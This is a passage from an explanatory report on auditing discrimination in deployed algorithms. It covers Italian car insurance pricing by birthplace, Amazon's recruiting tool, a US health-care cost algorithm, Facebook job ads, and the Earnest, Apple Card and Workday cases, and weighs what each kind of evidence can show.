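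The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the city has not used the model since early 2022. The city also stopped developing a replacement because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin. The entry also says that the algorithm did not process age. This contradicts the journalists' tests and the city's own evaluation, which ranked age as by far the most important input, so anyone relying on the register would have been misled about the influence of age.

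### Birthplace and the price of car insurance in Italy

Drivers in Italy must buy liability insurance, and insurers must offer it to every driver. Price comparison websites ask for a driver's sex and place of birth, although the *Test-Achats* ruling forbids insurers from pricing by sex. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues ran a paired-input test on one of these websites without the insurers' help.

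In July 2020 the researchers requested quotes for 2,160 invented drivers. They combined both sexes and six birthplaces with different ages, home cities, cars, mileages and claims histories, so each driver had a counterpart who differed only in birthplace or only in sex. They requested quotes for matching drivers close together and in random order, so that a price change during the day would not look like discrimination. They also repeated some requests exactly to measure noise.

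In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in January 2024 with 7,680 requests. They changed the foreign birthplaces to Morocco and China, the countries of origin of Italy's largest African and Asian communities. The table gives the median difference from the price for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The last row compares women with men.

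| Driver | Cheapest quote, 2020 | Average of five cheapest, 2020 | Cheapest quote, 2024 | Average of five cheapest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome | +€10 | +€7 | +€8 | +€2 |
| Born in Naples | +€27 | +€53 | +€29 | +€113 |
| Born in Romania | +€17 | +€39 | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Ghana | +€57 | +€84 | not tested | not tested |
| Born in Laos | +€56 | +€78 | not tested | not tested |
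| Born in Morocco | not tested | not tested | +€125 | +€252 |
| Born in China | not tested | not tested | +€103 | +€128 |
| Woman instead of man | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

In extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more than one born in Milan. The 2024 figures show that birthplace still affected prices three and a half years later. They are larger, but the second study tested different countries and a different mix of drivers, so the increase does not show that discrimination grew.

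The median difference for sex was zero, but individual differences went in both directions. For the five cheapest quotes in 2020, the middle 90 percent of differences ran from €173 in women's favour to €187 in men's. Identical requests differed by much less, from −€6 to €11. But Fabris and colleagues also found that in 84 percent of the cases with the largest gaps in favour of men, the company with the cheapest quote for the man was missing from the woman's results. So she saw a higher price, but this may be because of how the website collects quotes and not because of an insurer's formula. To check this, the researchers requested 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website, and found that both birthplace and sex affected its prices there too.

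Insurers have offered several justifications for using birthplace. One insurer told regulators that it stood for the country where a driver had learned to drive, under different rules and road signs. This cannot explain why someone born in Naples pays more than someone born in Milan, and birthplace is a poor guide to where a person learned to drive if they moved to Italy as a baby. Accident statistics cannot explain much of the surcharge for drivers born in Laos either, since only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. Four of the nine insurers did not appear to use birthplace or sex, which makes it hard to argue that insurers need them.

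A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* ran a smaller test and asked four insurers for an explanation, and two replied. Genertel denied using birthplace and said that invented details produce unrealistic profiles. But an insurer has to quote for new customers it knows nothing about, so it is unclear why an invented driver with plausible details should get a different price. Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and have fewer accidents. If that were the main reason for the price differences across the market, drivers born abroad would pay less than drivers who were born in Milan and still live there, but the studies generally found that they pay more.

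Italy's regulators had objected to the practice years before either study. In 2010 a Tunisian man who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer over a 30 percent surcharge. The national anti-discrimination office recommended equal prices for Italians and foreigners in 2012, and the insurance regulator, IVASS, asked companies in 2014 to stop using country of birth. Neither was binding. According to AlgorithmWatch, one insurer, Linear, stopped using nationality after a court decree in Bologna in 2018.

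Rondina and colleagues add that a 2021 EU directive rules out surcharges based on nationality. It may not rule out surcharges based on birthplace, because someone born in Morocco can be an Italian citizen. IVASS and the competition authority have since opened a joint inquiry into car insurance, due to finish by the end of 2027. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Competition Authority–IVASS* lists no-claims bonuses, access to data, compensation and the public comparison tool as the inquiry's subjects, but not birthplace.

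### Amazon's experimental recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

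The account comes from five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. They did not say how many stars a résumé lost for containing the word "women's", and no outsider has tested the models. The word is also only a marker of sex, so a man who had coached a women's team would presumably have lost points too, while a woman whose résumé never used the word would not.

Dastin attributes the bias to training data from the previous ten years, when most applicants were men. A shortage of women alone would not cause it. If 1,000 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 10 percent of each, the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired. The penalty could be explained if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models rewarded any résumé that resembled most earlier ones. The article does not specify what the models learned to predict, so either explanation is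 possible.

Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms its engineers had found, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides showing bias, the tool had recommended unqualified people almost at random.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Both accounts could be true if recruiters saw the ratings and then made their own assessments. The case is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to penalise a marker of sex, but it does not establish that anyone missed out on a job because of the penalty.

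### How access shaped the evidence

The four investigations depended on very different kinds of access, which largely determined what they could establish.

| System | Source of access | Strength of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | A regulator's legal powers | Conclusive that the model used nationality | How many people it selected because of nationality |
| Rotterdam welfare | Freedom of information requests and an accidental leak | Strong for sex, with measured effects; weaker for ethnicity | Whether the people flagged had broken the rules more often |
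| Italian car insurance | Public websites | Strong for birthplace, and repeated | Which formula or data produced each price |
| Amazon recruiting | Anonymous insiders | Plausible, but without measurements | Size of the penalty and its effect on applicants |

The Italian studies are the easiest to check, because anyone can request a quote, and they measured prices that insurers were offering. Researchers who had the Rotterdam model itself could run a wider range of tests, including on combinations of characteristics that an outsider might never have thought to try. The Dutch scorecard, though, provides some of the strongest evidence on whether a system uses an attribute at all, and the authority would not have learned the answer if it had accepted the tax service's first reply.

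Auditors cannot count on getting or keeping this kind of access. Dozens of other cities refused to give journalists the access that Rotterdam gave them. In 2024 the Italian comparison website blocked automated requests, so Rondina and colleagues had to collect some quotes by hand and drop several profiles that the first study had tested.

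## Deployed systems in which the influence ran through other variables

A US health-care algorithm, Facebook's advertising system, a student-loan scorecard, the Apple Card and Workday's hiring software have faced complaints of discrimination. Nobody has shown that any of them used the protected attribute as an input. The complaints concern other variables, such as medical spending or the college a person attended. Whether the complaints are right depends largely on which of these variables could justifiably affect the decision.

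### Medical spending as a measure of illness

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at an academic medical centre. It did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, because sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, which *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes largely to their barriers to getting care.

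Race affects access to care, which affects spending, which affects the risk score. The programme considered spending only because illness also affects it.

Suppose that each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for it. A programme that accepts everyone with predicted costs of at least $9,000 would accept a White patient with five illnesses, whose predicted costs are $10,000, but reject a Black patient with five, whose predicted costs are $7,500. A Black patient would need six illnesses to be accepted.

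Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The 46.5 percent figure comes from a simulation that gave the places of healthier White patients to sicker Black patients, so a new model trained to predict illness would not necessarily produce the same share.

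The algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it did so equally well for Black and White patients, so checking its accuracy by race would not have revealed the bias. A paired-input test would also have missed it, because race was not an input that testers could change. The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. They could do this because hospitals have other records of patients' health, whereas courts have no record of the offences that police missed. Even hospital records may understate the bias, since people who see doctors less often also get fewer diagnoses.

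Predicting costs was not justified because the programme was meant for people who were ill, not people whose care was expensive. A hospital that wanted only to save money would have a better reason to predict costs, but it should predict the costs that extra care could prevent. The 2025 study of racial biases in health-care data compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible prediction targets, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Its method is supposed to identify the least biased target before anyone builds a full model.

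*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* gives a slightly different reason for the lower costs, which is that Black patients are less likely to "seek or receive care". Even if not seeking care is a choice, that would not justify the algorithm, because a patient who avoids doctors is just as ill as one who can't get an appointment.

The checklist also puts the number of patients affected by such algorithms in the tens of millions. But as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, Obermeyer and colleagues warned that their findings came from one algorithm at one centre and might not apply elsewhere. The same indirect influence should exist wherever software uses cost to measure need and some patients have worse access to care, but its size could differ considerably.

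### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) showed that the platform's choice can skew the audience by demographic group even when the advertiser has targeted everyone.

"Discrimination through Optimization" found that both the advertiser's budget and the ad's content contributed to skews in who saw an ad on Facebook. Budget matters because advertisers compete for each person's attention. If others bid more to reach women, a low-budget ad will reach mostly men, even if nobody intended it to. Content matters because Facebook predicts which users will find an ad relevant.

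A mostly male audience for a job ad might simply reflect who is qualified for the job. To rule this out, Imana and colleagues, in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), ran pairs of ads at the same time for jobs that need similar qualifications but attract different sexes. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women.

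Suppose that 60 percent of the qualified drivers on Facebook are men. If only qualifications mattered, the Domino's and Instacart ads for drivers would both reach an audience about 60 percent male. If the Domino's ad reached 70 percent men and the Instacart ad 45 percent, qualifications could not explain the 25-point difference. Competition from other advertisers could not easily explain it either, because the ads ran at the same time. Imana and colleagues found a difference of this kind on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

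The method misses any influence that pushes both ads in the same direction. If Facebook showed every driving job mostly to men, the two audiences would look alike and the system would pass.

It also treats qualifications as the only acceptable explanation. Women may click on ads for pizza-delivery jobs less often than men do, and Facebook could argue that it is only showing people what interests them. That defence is reasonable for a shoe ad, but with a job ad, a woman who would have applied may never learn of the vacancy because other women weren't interested. Women's average interest is a poor reason to withhold the ad from her, much as their average lifespan was a poor reason to charge each woman more for a pension.

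In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case brought by the US Justice Department by agreeing to build a system that narrows the gap, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who do see it. Because the system is judged by that gap, Meta can't excuse a skewed audience by pointing to predicted clicks. In Europe, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither body is a court, and their conclusions are not binding.

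### A college's default rate in student lending

Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, settled an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general in 2025. The main allegation in the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* concerns the Cohort Default Rate, a measure published by the US Department of Education of how often each college's former students default on their loans. According to the attorney general, Earnest used this rate in its refinancing scorecard until September 2017, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points for it. A lower score could mean a higher interest rate or a rejection.

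Race allegedly affects the score through the applicant's college and that college's default rate. Suppose two applicants have the same income and have never missed a payment, but 3 percent of former students default at one applicant's college and 15 percent at the other's. If the scorecard deducts a point for each percentage point, the second applicant loses 12 more points because of how other people repaid their loans.

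The obvious justification for using the rate is that it helps predict default, but a lender would need evidence for this. According to the attorney general, people chose the scorecard's variables and weights because they supposed these would predict default. To defend the rate, a lender would need to show that it still predicts an applicant's repayment after accounting for their own income and credit history, and that its weight was no larger than the real difference in repayment justified. The settlement includes no approval rates by race and no repayment figures, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect or the strength of the justification.

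The attorney general made several other allegations:

- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.
- It designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have inherited their biases, as the invented bank's model did when it learned from clerks who had used race.
- Staff had to choose reasons for a rejection from a menu that at times left out educational variables, so some applicants received the wrong reason.
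- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a holder of at least a green card, before looking at whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked unequal outcomes by national origin.

Earnest denied the allegations and breaking the law, but it agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using both the default rate and a college's rank. The case shows what a regulator will object to, but it doesn't establish that the scorecard discriminated. The ban on the default rate may have changed little in practice, since, according to the attorney general, Earnest had stopped using it in that scorecard years earlier.

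The new record-keeping duties could matter more. Earnest must test its models every year and keep each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, along with the repayment history of any loan. With these records, an auditor could check whether a feature predicts default as strongly as its weight in the model implies. The auditor would probably still have to estimate applicants' race.

### The Apple Card investigation

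In 2019 customers complained that Goldman Sachs, the issuer of Apple's credit card, gave women lower credit limits than men or unfairly refused them accounts. New York's Department of Financial Services examined the records of nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that the regulator found no unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. According to *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had comparable results.

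This is good evidence that the bank did not treat women differently from men with the same finances. It is much better evidence than a few couples comparing their limits online, since a husband and wife can share a home and a bank account and still have different credit records.

But the comparison does not test whether the credit characteristics were fair. Suppose a bank sets limits at $1,000 for each year of credit history. A husband has 15 years of history, while his wife has five because the couple's earlier cards were in his name, so his limit is $15,000 and hers is $5,000. A woman with 15 years of history would also have got $15,000, so a comparison of equivalent applicants would show no disparity between men and women. This problem is called included-variable bias. Length of credit history may be a sound way to predict repayment, but the bank would have to show that separately.

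The regulator also looked for disparate impact. A finding of no *unlawful* impact could mean that women and men did about equally well overall, or that there was a gap and the regulator accepted the explanation for it. Comparing equivalent applicants cannot show which is true. Crowdfund Insider (2021) quotes Linda Lacewell, the head of the department, as calling the inquiry "a reminder of disparities in access to credit" and saying that both credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

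### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and got none of them. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports that some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, and that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which could indicate his race. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this, saying in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

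No court has found that the software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 decided less than some headlines implied. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge let claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. She also let a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. Workday had objected only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add this argument, as the law firm Duane Morris points out, so the judge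 did not have to decide whether it was sound.

In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone in their position. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

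### What evidence would show that Workday's software discriminates

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiffs in the age claim must prove a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. They do not have to prove at this stage that each applicant was qualified.

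The practice has to be Workday's own. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. If that rating disadvantages older people, Workday may be responsible. But if an employer sets its own filter and the software merely applies it, the judge considers Workday no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs therefore need records of which features each employer had switched on and which applicants those features scored. Workday argues that there is no evidence of any scoring for most of the 15,000.

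Comparing employers with and without the feature would help test for causation. Suppose that employers without it interview 20 percent of younger applicants and 16 percent of older ones, while employers with it interview 20 and 11 percent. The gap is 4 percentage points without the feature and 9 with it, which suggests that the feature adds 5. Employers that choose the feature might have favoured younger people anyway, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be better.

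Workday has made a rough version of this comparison in its own defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This does show that a rejection alone is little evidence about the software, but it is also weak evidence that the software had no effect. If a feature raised an older applicant's chance of rejection from 90 to 94 percent, their chance of getting through would fall by 40 percent, but nobody would notice this from their own applications.

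The other way would be a paired-input test. An expert could run real applications through the software twice, the second time replacing Morehouse with a similar college or filling a gap in employment, and see whether the rating changes. It is hard to predict whether replacing Morehouse would raise or lower the rating, since the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates linked to it. The test could also miss less direct influences. For example, an older applicant might describe a skill in outdated terms, and the software might fail to match it with the job posting.

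The plaintiffs may struggle to get the data for either test. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests private because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In the same ruling, which Maatman and colleagues describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data, which belongs to the employers. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court looked at the question again in July and reached the same answer.

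Workday says that the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not ruled on these arguments. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs still lack evidence for the last of the three things they must prove. In its 2025 order, the court suggested estimating age from graduation years, which would help if the records include them.

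Even if the effect on older applicants were proven, Workday would still have a defence. Their lower ratings could be lawful if they were caused by a lack of skills that the job needed, but would be much harder to defend if they were caused by employment gaps that had no bearing on the work.

### How the cases compare

| System | Route alleged | Justification | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
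| Health-care risk score | Race → access to care → spending → score | Spending reflects illness | Compare the health of patients with the same score | Bias found at one centre |
| Facebook job ads | Sex → predicted interest → who sees the ad | Relevance to the user | Pair ads for jobs with similar requirements | Skew that qualifications don't explain |
| Earnest | Race → college → default rate → score | The rate predicts default | None published | Settled without admission |
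| Apple Card | Sex → credit record → limit | The record predicts repayment | Compare applicants with equivalent records | No unlawful discrimination found |
| Workday | Race, age or disability → résumé → rating | The rating reflects qualifications | None published | No finding yet |

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the health-care algorithm by checking whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill, whereas New York's regulator checked whether Apple Card applicants with the same inputs got the same decision. The regulator's method alone would have missed the bias in the health-care algorithm, because Black and White patients with the same records got the same score.

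An auditor could also apply the health-care method to a credit card by comparing repayment among women and men whom the bank rated as equally risky. If the women repaid more reliably, the bank's inputs had understated their creditworthiness, even though the bank treated equivalent applicants alike. Lenders eventually learn which of the people they accept repay. Employers learn much less about the applicants they turn away, and Facebook may never find out whether a woman who didn't see a job ad would have applied.
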